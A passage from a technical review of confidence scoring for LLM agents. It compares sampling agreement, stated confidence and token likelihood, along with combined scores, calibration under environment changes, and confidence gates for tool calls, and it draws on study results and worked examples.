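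The larger model's results did change in MiniHouse, which allows a comparison of methods that used similar amounts of compute. Verification replaces an action unless at least two of three reworded prompts reproduce it.

| Method | Tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per action | 86.7% | 6.3 |
| Verification with reworded prompts | 91.7% | 24.9 |
| Majority of four samples | 91.7% | 25.3 |
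| Majority of two to four samples, stopping early if they agree | 93.3% | 13.9 |

Verification gains nothing over an ordinary majority vote that made about the same number of calls, but it seems to gain five points over one sample per action. The last three rows differ by a single task out of 60. Like the majority vote, MLE-World's random gate was a useful control, although it didn't match the confidence gate's running time.

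### Agents with an accurate simulator

Better predictions may not solve the problem, because agents may not use them well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) let nine models that can process images try out actions in a simulator before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate and left no errors for a confidence score to detect.

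Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models by 4 to 8 points, raised that of two by 1 or 2 points, and left one unchanged. Some gains were clear, such as GPT-5's rise from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake task. But performance fell further when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting.

The models differed widely in how often they used the simulator. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every agent task, GPT-5 in 21% and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. On questions about images, where a video generator served as the simulator, five of the nine models used it less than 1% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use such a tool better.

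The failures often came from how the agents used the predictions. Some kept simulating and replanning without making progress, and others misread the result. Agents that called the simulator more succeeded less often, though harder tasks probably prompt more calls. Many agents simulated only the action they already preferred. On image questions, where the simulator could be wrong, this sometimes produced a plausible picture that supported a mistaken guess.

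Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several alternatives and compare the results. Software can enforce this by requesting a prediction for every candidate action and deciding which ones to check, so the agent doesn't have to judge when a prediction would be useful.

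## What does combining the scores add?

Averaging sampling agreement and verbalized confidence detects errors better than either score alone, and with reasoning models, two samples give most of the benefit. However, this evidence comes from question answering. Averaging also cannot catch a mistake that a model makes in every sample with high stated confidence.

### Two samples, four levels

Del and colleagues combined the two scores for their three reasoning models with a weighted average:

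$$\text{combined} = \lambda \cdot \text{agreement} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{verbalized confidence}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

Suppose the migration agent samples two predictions, and the model's stated confidence is always either 0.95 or 0.70. Agreement is 1 if the predictions match and 0.5 if they differ. If they differ, the software picks one at random and uses its stated confidence. The combined score has four levels, while each score alone has two.

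| | Model states 0.95 | Model states 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples match | 0.975 | 0.85 |
| Samples differ | 0.725 | 0.60 |

With two samples, averaging agreement and stated confidence does little more than break ties in agreement. Every case with matching samples ranks above every case with differing ones, and stated confidence only decides the order within each row. With equal weights, stated confidence could reverse the order of the rows only if two stated values were more than 0.5 apart, which should be rare because most stated values are high.

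There are many ties to break. Suppose two samples match for 95% of the questions that a model gets right and 54% of those it gets wrong. A right answer then outranks a wrong one in 43.7% of pairs, ranks below it in 2.7% and ties with it in 53.6%. The AUROC is 0.705, almost exactly what agreement between two samples achieved on the mathematics tasks. Verbalized confidence reached 0.734 on the same tasks. If it ranks the tied pairs equally well, the AUROC rises to

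$$0.437 + 0.536 \times 0.734 = 0.830.$$

The measured value was 0.842. The 95% and 54% are invented, but they show that breaking ties could account for most of the improvement over agreement.

The table gives the combined score's AUROC, averaged over the three models. The last column gives the AUROC of the better of the two single scores with eight samples, which is verbalized confidence in every row.

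| Tasks | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 5 | Combined, 8 | Best single score, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.814 |
| Science and technology | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 | 0.783 |
| Humanities | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.726 |

When all scores use two samples, the combined score beats both single scores on all 17 tasks, by 3 to 7 points. With eight samples, it still beats them on all 17, by 1 to 5 points.

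Two combined samples beat eight samples of either score alone on 14 tasks. The exceptions are AIME, law and a set of graduate-level science questions. In mathematics, nearly all of the lead over verbalized confidence comes from AIME, where verbalized confidence did poorly. On the two larger mathematics sets, two combined samples average 0.816 and eight samples of verbalized confidence average 0.812. That is still a good result with a quarter of the samples. On AIME and law, where agreement works best, the combined score came close to agreement alone, so an agent doesn't need to know in advance which score suits its task.

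The exact weight hardly matters. Del and colleagues found nearly the same AUROC for any mixture that included both scores, and it dropped only when they removed one. For two samples, the four levels may explain this, because raising $\lambda$ above 0.5 doesn't change their order. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a difference of more than 0.056 in stated confidence outweighs a mismatch between the samples, but agreement still breaks ties between predictions with the same stated confidence.

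An agent could also use its extra call to have the model review its first reasoning trace and state a confidence. In mathematics, the best of three such reviews had an AUROC of 0.738, far below the 0.842 from drawing a fresh sample and taking an average.

### How much can a second score add?

A simple model shows how the benefit depends on the overlap between two scores. Assume that each score follows a normal distribution among right predictions and another among wrong ones, with the same spread in both groups. Assume too that both scores have the same AUROC, $A$, and that their correlation within each group is $\rho$. The best linear mixture then gives them equal weight, and its AUROC is

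$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(A)\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two scores with an AUROC of 0.75, this gives 0.83 if they are uncorrelated, 0.78 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.8.

The correlation between two scores has to be measured separately for right and wrong predictions. Useful scores tend to be higher for right predictions, so two of them will correlate across all predictions even if they are uncorrelated within each group. If half the predictions were right, the uncorrelated pair above would have an overall correlation of 0.19.

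The formula is only a rough guide because agreement between two samples is far from normally distributed. In mathematics, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.734 and 0.706. If they were uncorrelated, the same statistical model would predict a combined AUROC of 0.80, which is less than the 0.842 that Del and colleagues found.

They also measured the rank correlation between agreement and verbalized confidence. It was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, and combining the scores helped most in both cases. The correlation rose with more samples, but part of that rise may be because agreement can take more values when there are more samples.

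Adding a much weaker score can make predictions worse. *Last Step Matters* (2026) followed agents through tasks with up to 80 tool calls and scored each run by stated confidence and by token probabilities, without combining them. Confidence stated at the last step predicted task success better than the highest token entropy in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The median AUROC was 0.86 for stated confidence and 0.71 for entropy. Under the assumptions above, if those two scores had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, combining them with the best weights would still give an AUROC of 0.86, and weighting them equally would lower it to 0.83.

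### Bringing in token likelihood

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced a widely cited combination, but it leaves out token likelihood, which they used only as a baseline. Their score is

$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S.$$

Here $O$ measures how well five samples agree with the answer, using a small model that detects contradictions and a check for exact matches. $S$ is the average of the model's replies to two follow-up questions about whether its answer is right. The model chooses between "correct" (1), "incorrect" (0) and "not sure" (0.5) because, when asked for a number, it nearly always gave one above 90. If three of the migration agent's five samples agreed with its prediction and two contradicted it, and the model answered "correct" and then "not sure", the score would be $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3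 \times 0.75 = 0.645$.

For GPT-3.5's answers to school mathematics problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.951, compared with 0.831 for the model's verdict alone. But the samples used step-by-step reasoning and the answer they checked did not. When Chen and Mueller removed the reasoning from the samples, the AUROC fell to 0.837. Most of the gain on these problems therefore came from checking an answer given without reasoning against answers that used it. On trivia questions, combining the scores seems to have helped even without reasoning. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.655 for the verdict and 0.689 for plain sampling.

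A log-probability such as −0.02 is on a different scale from an agreement of 0.6, so software has to rescale them before adding them. One way is to subtract each score's average and divide by its standard deviation. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) does this to add stated confidence to a measure of hedging in the reasoning trace, and needs only one sample. An agent would need a batch of earlier predictions to estimate the averages.

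Multiplication avoids the problem of scale, since doubling one factor doesn't change the ranking. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply an uncertainty from token probabilities by the average dissimilarity between the answer and $M$ samples:

$$u = u_{\text{likelihood}} \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the similarity of sample $i$ to the answer, from 0 to 1. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarization. To evaluate a score, they rejected up to half the answers and measured the improvement in the rest, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For answers made of the most likely token at each step, the product beat the likelihood score alone in all 27 comparisons. In question answering, it raised perplexity's average result from 0.42 to 0.49. It also worked better than a sum.

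Multiplying the scores seems a poor choice for tool calls, however. If every sample is identical to the prediction, the dissimilarity is zero, and so is the product, whatever the token probabilities are. In the earlier example of a wrong call with one token at 0.95 and a right call with one at 0.99, ten samples left the two calls tied 54% of the time. The product would leave them tied too, while a sum would rank the right one higher. Vashurin and colleagues used a graded measure of similarity between texts, which makes exact zeros less likely.

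Fixed formulas also have a mixed record on code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) used three mixtures of likelihood and consistency to predict whether generated programs were correct. The mixtures were competitive, but none had the highest AUROC for any model-benchmark pair.

### Learning the weights from past results

An agent that keeps logs can learn each score's weight instead of choosing it. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers on answers already marked right or wrong, using many scores, including token probabilities, sampling measures, verbalized confidence and P(True). Across four models and several kinds of task, the best classifier had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and sometimes needed only about 100 marked answers.

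The researchers used the test answers to pick the best single score, which a deployed agent can't do and which makes that score harder to beat. But they also counted the best of four ways to build the classifier, which favours the combination. On 1,052 programming problems, combining scores gave consistent but small gains, from 0.84–0.87 to 0.85–0.89. Classifiers that used only sampling measures did nearly as well as those that used every score, while those that used only the token probabilities of a single reply added little. Calibration improved more clearly, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.06 for the best classifier.

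Information from outside the model may add more than another score from the model itself. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b mark pupils' answers to science questions as correct or incorrect. They used a tenth of the 4,562 answers to train a classifier on the three signals and the length of the pupil's answer. In one version, they added a measure of ambiguity, which they calculated by grouping similar answers and measuring how mixed the human marks were in each group.

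| Score | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Likelihood | 0.218 | 0.096 |
| Agreement | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| All three, with answer length | 0.172 | 0.066 |
| The same, with ambiguity | 0.138 | 0.044 |

Lower is better in both columns. Combining the three signals lowered the Brier score by 0.014 compared with agreement alone, and adding ambiguity lowered it by another 0.034. With ambiguity included, the 60% of marks with the highest confidence were about 90% accurate, compared with 70.4% for all marks. The study covers one model and one set of questions, but a migration agent could use the same idea by grouping similar past migrations and checking how often their outcomes differed.

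None of these studies tested its combined score on tool calls or on predictions of what an action will do. The programming problems come closest, because running a program determines whether it is right. But the score there rates the program the model wrote, and a prediction that a program will crash can be correct even though the program is wrong. In the nearest test on tool calls, Ye and colleagues found that the version of P(True) that lists ten samples in its prompt did worse than token likelihood alone.

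An agent would probably also need separate weights for each kind of prediction. Lin and colleagues note that an agent's confidence that it should call a tool can be too high while its confidence in its final answer is too low, or the reverse, so one correction can't fix both.

### Errors that every score misses

Suppose the migration agent predicts success in every sample, with a token probability near 1 and a stated confidence of 100%. Any combined score that rises with each of these signals will rank this prediction at the top, whatever the weights, even if the table contains duplicates.

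*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such errors were in models from 2023 and 2024. It counted a wrong answer as a "delusion" if its confidence was higher than the average for right answers. The table shows the share of wrong trivia answers that met this definition after the researchers converted each score to ranks.

| Model | Likelihood | Agreement | P(True) | All three combined |
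|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8% | 32.1% | 19.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.7% | 41.9% | 35.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 23.3% |

The combination missed fewer of these errors than any of its parts for all five models in this comparison, on two sets of questions. It still missed between 13% and 29% of the wrong answers. The threshold is also strict. It is the average score of the right answers, and many right answers fall below it, so a gate that used it would reject those too.

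Converting the scores to ranks made a large difference. Without this step, the combined score for Qwen2.5 72B left 33.9% of the errors undetected, compared with 23.4% for likelihood alone, probably because P(True) was high for most wrong answers.

Asking the models to reconsider didn't solve the problem of confident errors, because they kept these answers more often than other wrong ones. In an experiment with questions about invented entities, Xu and colleagues traced part of the cause to training data. For each confident error, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions with the same answer. When they removed the similar questions and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of migration scripts that worked might be overconfident in predicting that a new one will work.

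Ding's 2026 audit suggests that such errors are tied to particular questions. On 28% of the graduate-level science questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confidently wrong result (at least 80% agreement and at most 30% of samples correct). The participants had written their own prompts, so rewording the request would not have exposed these errors. A few of the questions may have had a wrong answer key.

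Ding also averaged the ranks of agreement, verbalized confidence and P(True) on 50 of the questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The average had a correlation of 0.30 with correctness, no better than the 0.31 for agreement alone. Its calibration error was much lower, at 0.13 compared with 0.30 to 0.39 for the individual scores, but that could be a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 and the model gets about half of these questions right.

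Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's in 56%. An agent that chooses from a list of outcomes could therefore shuffle the list between samples. This may reveal disagreement that doesn't appear when the prompt is identical each time, without drawing extra samples.

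### Would a second model help?

A different model may not share the first one's mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model write an answer and computed the answer's perplexity from a second model's token probabilities. The second model processes the answer once and doesn't generate any text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this perplexity score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's token entropy.

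The next table compares it with two scores that take more compute, for pairs in which the checking model was at least five points more accurate. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters.

| Score | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking model's perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Whether the checking model gives the same answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
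| Semantic entropy of ten samples from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

One answer from a different model, used as a check, was a better error signal than ten samples from the same model on three of the four sets. Part of this advantage came from the checking model being the better model. In one mathematics pair, the first model solved 37% of the problems and the checking model solved 90%, so an agent with access to both should have used the checking model's answer from the start.

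The checking model doesn't always have to be much stronger than the model it checks. On MMLU, the size of its lead in accuracy made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. On trivia questions with a source text, a larger lead helped. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B on these questions, with a lead of one point, the perplexity score had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847.

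More capable models also share confident errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Given how often each model picked each option, chance would have produced a match on 38% of them. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as each Claude model on at most 63% of the 46 questions. At least a third of the answers it shared with Sonnet or Haiku were therefore wrong.

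Requiring more models to agree removes more errors but also many right answers. Xu and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B's trivia answers against three other models. At first, Llama answered 69.3% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. Keeping only the answers that all three other models supported cut wrong answers to 2.7% of all questions, but right answers fell to 31.1%. Giving Llama 20 relevant passages raised right answers to 88.2%, though it left more errors (9.5%) than the agreement filter did. Similarly, a second model can't supply the customer records missing from the migration agent's prompt.

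## Does a combined score keep its advantage when the environment changes?

A brief search found no study that tests a combined score on predictions of an action's outcome both in the environment where developers tuned the score and in a changed one. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) describes the transfer of confidence signals to new models and new kinds of runs as an open question. The nearest evidence, from question answering and from whole tasks, suggests that combined scores can keep a small lead on unfamiliar tasks, but their thresholds often stop working. If a tool changes and the prompt doesn't mention it, combining scores gives almost no protection, because they all come from the same outdated expectation.

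### Ranking, threshold and weights

Distribution shift can damage a combined score's ranking, its threshold or its fitted weights. The ranking fails if wrong predictions start to score as high as right ones. Even if the ranking holds, the threshold fails if a score of 0.9 no longer means that 90% of predictions with that score are right. Weights fitted to past results may suit the old environment better than the new one.

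A threshold can fail even if the ranking is untouched. Suppose that right predictions become rarer, but the scores of right predictions and the scores of wrong ones keep the same distributions. AUROC then stays the same, while the probability $p$ behind each score changes to $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of right predictions in the old environment and $\pi'$ the share in the new one. If the share falls from 80% to 40%, predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.90 are now right only 60% of the time. To get back to 90%, the gate's threshold would have to rise to 0.98. This correction is easy because the agent only needs enough recent outcomes to estimate $\pi'$, but it can't repair a damaged ranking.

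The equal-weight average of agreement and stated confidence from the Tartu study has no fitted weights that could become outdated when the environment changes. It can still lose its advantage if one of its parts stops being informative. In function calls, for example, samples seldom differ. If they agree on every call, the average is $(1+v)/2$, where $v$ is the stated confidence, and it ranks predictions exactly as stated confidence alone would.

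A score can also start to rank predictions in the wrong order. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested token likelihood, agreement across runs and self-assessment as predictors of task success, using five models and four sets of multi-turn tool tasks. One likelihood score multiplies the token probabilities in each action and averages the products over turns. For GPT-4o mini, this score had an AUROC of 0.62 on general function-calling tasks and 0.64 on retail tasks, but 0.47 on airline tasks and 0.38 on telecom tasks. The intervals typically extend about 0.10 in each direction, so the telecom result may be no worse than chance, but either way the score is little use for a gate there. Agreement across runs was often the best predictor, though no family of scores was reliable for every model and domain.

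An average can turn such a failure into a loss for the whole score. Under the earlier assumption of normally distributed scores, the equal-weight average of two uncorrelated scores with AUROCs of $A_1$ and $A_2$ has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1)+\Phi^{-1}(A_2)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Averaging two scores with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 gives a combined score with an AUROC of 0.86. If the second score's AUROC falls to 0.38 in a new environment, the combined score's AUROC drops to 0.65, while the first score alone would still have 0.80.

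Even when a combined score uses equal weights, rescaling the likelihood score before adding it introduces numbers fitted to past data. Suppose software divides each score by its standard deviation in last year's logs. If agreement between samples now varies only a quarter as much, it has a quarter of its intended influence on the combined score.

### When "delete" stops archiving

Suppose the migration agent removes duplicate customer records before it adds the uniqueness rule. Its `delete` function has always moved records to an archive. An update makes deletion permanent but doesn't change the function's name or description.

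The agent predicts the result of its next call. All ten samples predict that the record will go to the archive, the outcome token has a probability of 0.97, and the model states 95% confidence. The average of agreement and stated confidence is

$$\frac{1.00+0.95}{2} = 0.975,$$

and the prediction is wrong.

Changing the weights can't help here, as with any error that all the scores miss. Recalibration can't help either, because if a correct prediction about a function that lists records also scores 0.975, both predictions get the same new value. The model reads the same prompt as before the update, so its scores don't change, and an agent that monitors only its own confidence will detect nothing unusual.

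The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate if the predictions that have become wrong used to score like any other right prediction. Each of them is then as likely to score above a right prediction as below it. If they make up a fraction $f$ of all wrong predictions, an AUROC of $A$ becomes

$$A' = (1-f)A + \frac{f}{2}.$$

Suppose a combined score has an AUROC of 0.85 and the best single score has 0.75. If an update to the environment then causes half of the wrong predictions, and both scores do no better than chance at separating those errors from correct predictions, their AUROCs fall to 0.675 and 0.625. The combined score's lead halves from 0.10 to 0.05.

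The update harms the gate more visibly. If 900 of 1,000 predictions were right before the update, and the threshold accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the gate accepts 740 predictions, of which 2.7% are wrong. If the update makes 100 of the right predictions wrong, the gate still accepts the same 740, but 13.5% of them are now wrong. The old threshold is probably also too low, because the agent can no longer restore a record it deletes by mistake.

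Sampling works much better when a tool is unfamiliar, because the model has no strong expectation of what the tool does and its samples vary. Suppose the vendor instead replaces `delete` with `retire_record` and describes it only as retiring a record. Four of ten samples predict archiving, three permanent deletion, two a hidden flag and one an error. If the agent predicts archiving and states 70% confidence, the average of sample agreement and stated confidence is $(0.4+0.7)/2 = 0.55$, and a gate with a threshold of 0.75 withholds the call.

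Sampled predictions don't necessarily disagree just because a function is new. If a new function called `archive_record` actually deleted records, the model would probably predict archiving in all ten samples. Disagreement depends on whether the prompt includes evidence against that prediction, which a changelog or an accurate description could provide. But Kovalenko and Redchych found that function descriptions may not mention destructive effects. Calling `delete` on a dummy record after each update would be a safer check than any of the three scores.

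### Trained confidence on unfamiliar questions

The most complete comparison of scores when the test data differ from the training data is on question answering. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems to state its confidence more accurately. They then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight other sets, mostly of factual and reading questions.

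One part of the training was reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = z - (c-z)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model actually writes, and at first fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage, CalibSFT, which fine-tunes the model on its own answers with new confidence values. Each value is halfway between the share of 50 attempts that were right and the correctness of the particular answer. If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The data contain equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model practises the whole range.

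Wang and colleagues also computed scores that they call token probability and self-consistency, but both are versions of stated confidence. For "token probability", they take the model's probabilities for the first digit after the decimal point and compute a weighted average:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.86. The score doesn't use the tokens of the answer itself. For "self-consistency", the software takes a majority vote over several answers, usually four, and averages the confidence stated each time the winning answer was given. The size of the majority isn't part of the score, so three matching answers out of four can score as high as four out of four.

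In the table, the arrows lead from reinforcement learning alone to reinforcement learning after CalibSFT. The untrained model appears separately.

| Questions | Score | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated, untrained model | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| Mathematics | Stated | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.144 → 0.128 | 0.145 → 0.086 |
| Mathematics | Weighted digits | 0.836 → 0.877 | 0.144 → 0.128 | 0.150 → 0.101 |
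| Mathematics | Average over the majority | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.131 → 0.114 | 0.176 → 0.097 |
| Other | Stated, untrained model | 0.657 | 0.452 | 0.469 |
| Other | Stated | 0.694 → 0.713 | 0.311 → 0.232 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Other | Weighted digits | 0.697 → 0.715 | 0.312 → 0.228 | 0.305 → 0.193 |
| Other | Average over the majority | 0.708 → 0.725 | 0.306 → 0.228 | 0.305 → 0.182 |

Averaging stated confidence over the answers that agree with the majority ranks answers slightly better than a single stated confidence, both on mathematics and elsewhere. With reinforcement learning alone, the lead is 0.030 on mathematics and 0.015 elsewhere. After both training stages, it is 0.013 and 0.012. Averaging requires at least four times as many answers, and part of the lead may come from judging the majority answer instead of a single one.

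Ranking improved much less on the other questions than on mathematics, while most of the improvement in calibration carried over. Reinforcement learning alone raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.105 on mathematics but by only 0.037 on the other questions. It lowered the calibration error by 0.199 on mathematics and by 0.158 on the others. On the other questions, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut the calibration error from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had become worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, yet a developer who checked only calibration would think that the training had transferred well.

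Even with the improved calibration, a fixed threshold would be unreliable. On one set of factual questions, the model trained only with reinforcement learning was right about 23% of the time, but its average confidence was about 75%. A threshold of 0.7 that worked well on mathematics could let through most of its mistakes. Adding CalibSFT cut the calibration error on this set from 0.524 to 0.309, which is still large.

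Outside mathematics, the fully trained model would have had a better average Brier score if it had always reported its accuracy on the question set instead of stating a confidence for each answer. This constant would have scored about 0.21, compared with the 0.232 the model achieved. On mathematics, it would have scored about 0.19, much worse than the model's 0.128. A constant can't rank answers, but for an agent that needs probabilities in a new environment, a few dozen recorded outcomes may be more useful than elaborate training in the old one.

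### Moving fitted weights to new tasks

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) provides the closest test of whether fitted weights transfer. It uses 48 features of an agent's run to predict whether the agent's answer is right. The features describe the log-probabilities of the agent's tokens, including how they vary within a step, how they change from one step to the next, and their values at the start and end. Logistic regression fits a weight to each feature. The resulting score doesn't use sampling disagreement or stated confidence, and it is available only after the run ends.

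The researchers fitted the weights on one set of tasks and applied them unchanged to another. The table compares these transferred weights with weights fitted to the new tasks, using a version of the combined score that drops unhelpful features.

| Fitted on | Moved to | AUROC, moved | AUROC, refitted | Calibration error, moved | Calibration error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
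| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate science) | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | MATH-500 | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| Seven sets together | GAIA | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.118 | 0.142 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the weights fitted on MMLU-Pro gave the same AUROC as refitted weights. But the calibration error was 16 times as high, so the old threshold no longer worked. With refitted weights, the Brier score was 0.090, which suggests that the agent solved only about a tenth of these questions, since always stating 10% would then score the same. The old weights presumably still reflected the higher success rate on MMLU-Pro. The correction for a changed success rate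 could remove much of the calibration error.

The weights fitted on SimpleQA seem to transfer poorly to GPQA. The combined score using those weights had an AUROC of 0.629 on GPQA, while the plain average of log-probabilities over the whole run, which has no fitted weights, reached 0.649. Different features matter on the two datasets. When Zhang and colleagues fitted weights directly to GPQA, the first and last steps dominated, whereas on SimpleQA the useful features were spread across the run.

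Fitting the weights to several task sets together made them more robust. On GAIA, weights fitted to the seven other sets together had a lower calibration error than weights fitted to GAIA itself. Weights from a single set gave errors above 0.25. The pooled weights still ranked runs less well than weights fitted to GAIA, so there is reason to refit when GAIA logs are available.

Changing the agent may matter as much as changing the task. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tests a separately trained predictor of task success on new agent systems and reports that how well its calibration transfers depends on the target system, even within one benchmark. Updating the agent's model could therefore make a threshold obsolete even if the tools stay the same.

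### Outcome predictions on new tasks

MLE-World is the only system here that predicts action outcomes and has been tested on new tasks. Ko and colleagues tested it on 300 programs from three machine-learning tasks excluded from its training. It predicted the terminal output correctly for 53.3% of these programs, compared with 77.9% on the familiar tasks. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 60.3% on the error class and from 78.1% to 44.7% on the validation score.

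The new tasks may have been no harder than the familiar ones. A large DeepSeek model trained on neither group predicted the terminal output correctly 41.1% of the time on the familiar tasks and 42.1% on the new ones. Its accuracy on the error class rose from 57.2% to 63.7%, slightly above MLE-World's. This is only a rough control, because the model's reasoning settings may have differed between the tests, but it suggests that much of MLE-World's drop came from its unfamiliarity with the new tasks.

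Ko and colleagues report only accuracy for the excluded tasks and don't test the confidence score or the gate on them. This omission matters because the confidence score is the probability of the error class, and the accuracy of that prediction fell by 26 points. If the score were calibrated, its average on these 300 programs would drop to about 0.60. If it stayed near 0.86, the gate would skip many runs that the agent needed. Checking this would require only the token probabilities, since the programs have already run.

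*ANTE* trains coding agents to forecast the results of their commands. Ge and colleagues tested their largest model more broadly, on eleven sets of questions about code execution, mathematics and science. It answered 83.3% correctly on average, compared with 77.1% for a similar model trained without forecasts. This is evidence that learning to forecast improved the model's reasoning elsewhere. But the researchers scored the answers, not the TRUST and ABSTAIN labels, so this result also doesn't show whether a trusted forecast remains more reliable in a new domain.

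The method also worked in two set-ups, one for repairing software repositories and one for terminal tasks. Ge and colleagues trained a separate model in each. The labels also had different meanings. In the repository set-up, training rewarded the label at each step whose test gave a clear result, while in the terminal set-up it rewarded only the last label of the run, according to whether the whole task succeeded. The method therefore transfers, but nobody moved a trained label from one set-up to the other.

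The evidence is more encouraging for stated confidence after tool use. Xuan and colleagues report that the benefits of their calibration reward carried over from a local search environment to noisy web services and to mathematics. The move to web services is a realistic change of tool, but their score is a single stated number about a final answer.

### A test that would answer the question

A decisive test would have agents predict the outcomes of the same actions in an old and a changed environment. For each action, the agent would choose from a fixed list of outcomes that includes changes to stored data as well as visible output. The software would record the sampled outcomes, the probability of each outcome token and the stated confidence. The test would need several kinds of environment change, because different kinds should make different parts of the combined score less reliable.

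| Change | Can the model see it? | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks with the same tools | Yes | Ranking and weights |
| An unfamiliar tool with a description | Yes | Ranking |
| `delete` becomes permanent, old description | No | Ranking under a hidden change |
| `delete` becomes permanent, new description | Yes | Whether the model uses the description |
| The same tools, but more of the difficult actions | Partly | Threshold |

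Testing the hidden change takes little extra work because the prompts are identical before and after it. Researchers can reuse the old predictions and scores and only need to run the actions again. They should run actions with random outcomes several times in both environments, since a chance timeout could otherwise look like an effect of the update.

Before the environment changed, the researchers would fit and then freeze everything a deployed agent would carry over: the weights, the rescaling, the thresholds, the sampling temperature and the rule for grouping outcomes. They would compare the frozen score with an equal-weight average and with weights refitted on 50 or 200 outcomes from the new environment. They would use AUROC to measure how the change affected the ranking, and the error rate among accepted predictions to measure how well the threshold still worked. If refitting raised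 AUROC, the old weights had made the ranking worse.

Every score should use the same samples, so that none gains an advantage from having more, as one did in 2023. From two reasoning traces per action, the software can compute agreement between the two predicted outcomes, the average stated confidence, the average probability of the predicted outcome and any combination of these. Another baseline should use the same resources to check the tool, for instance by calling it on a dummy record.

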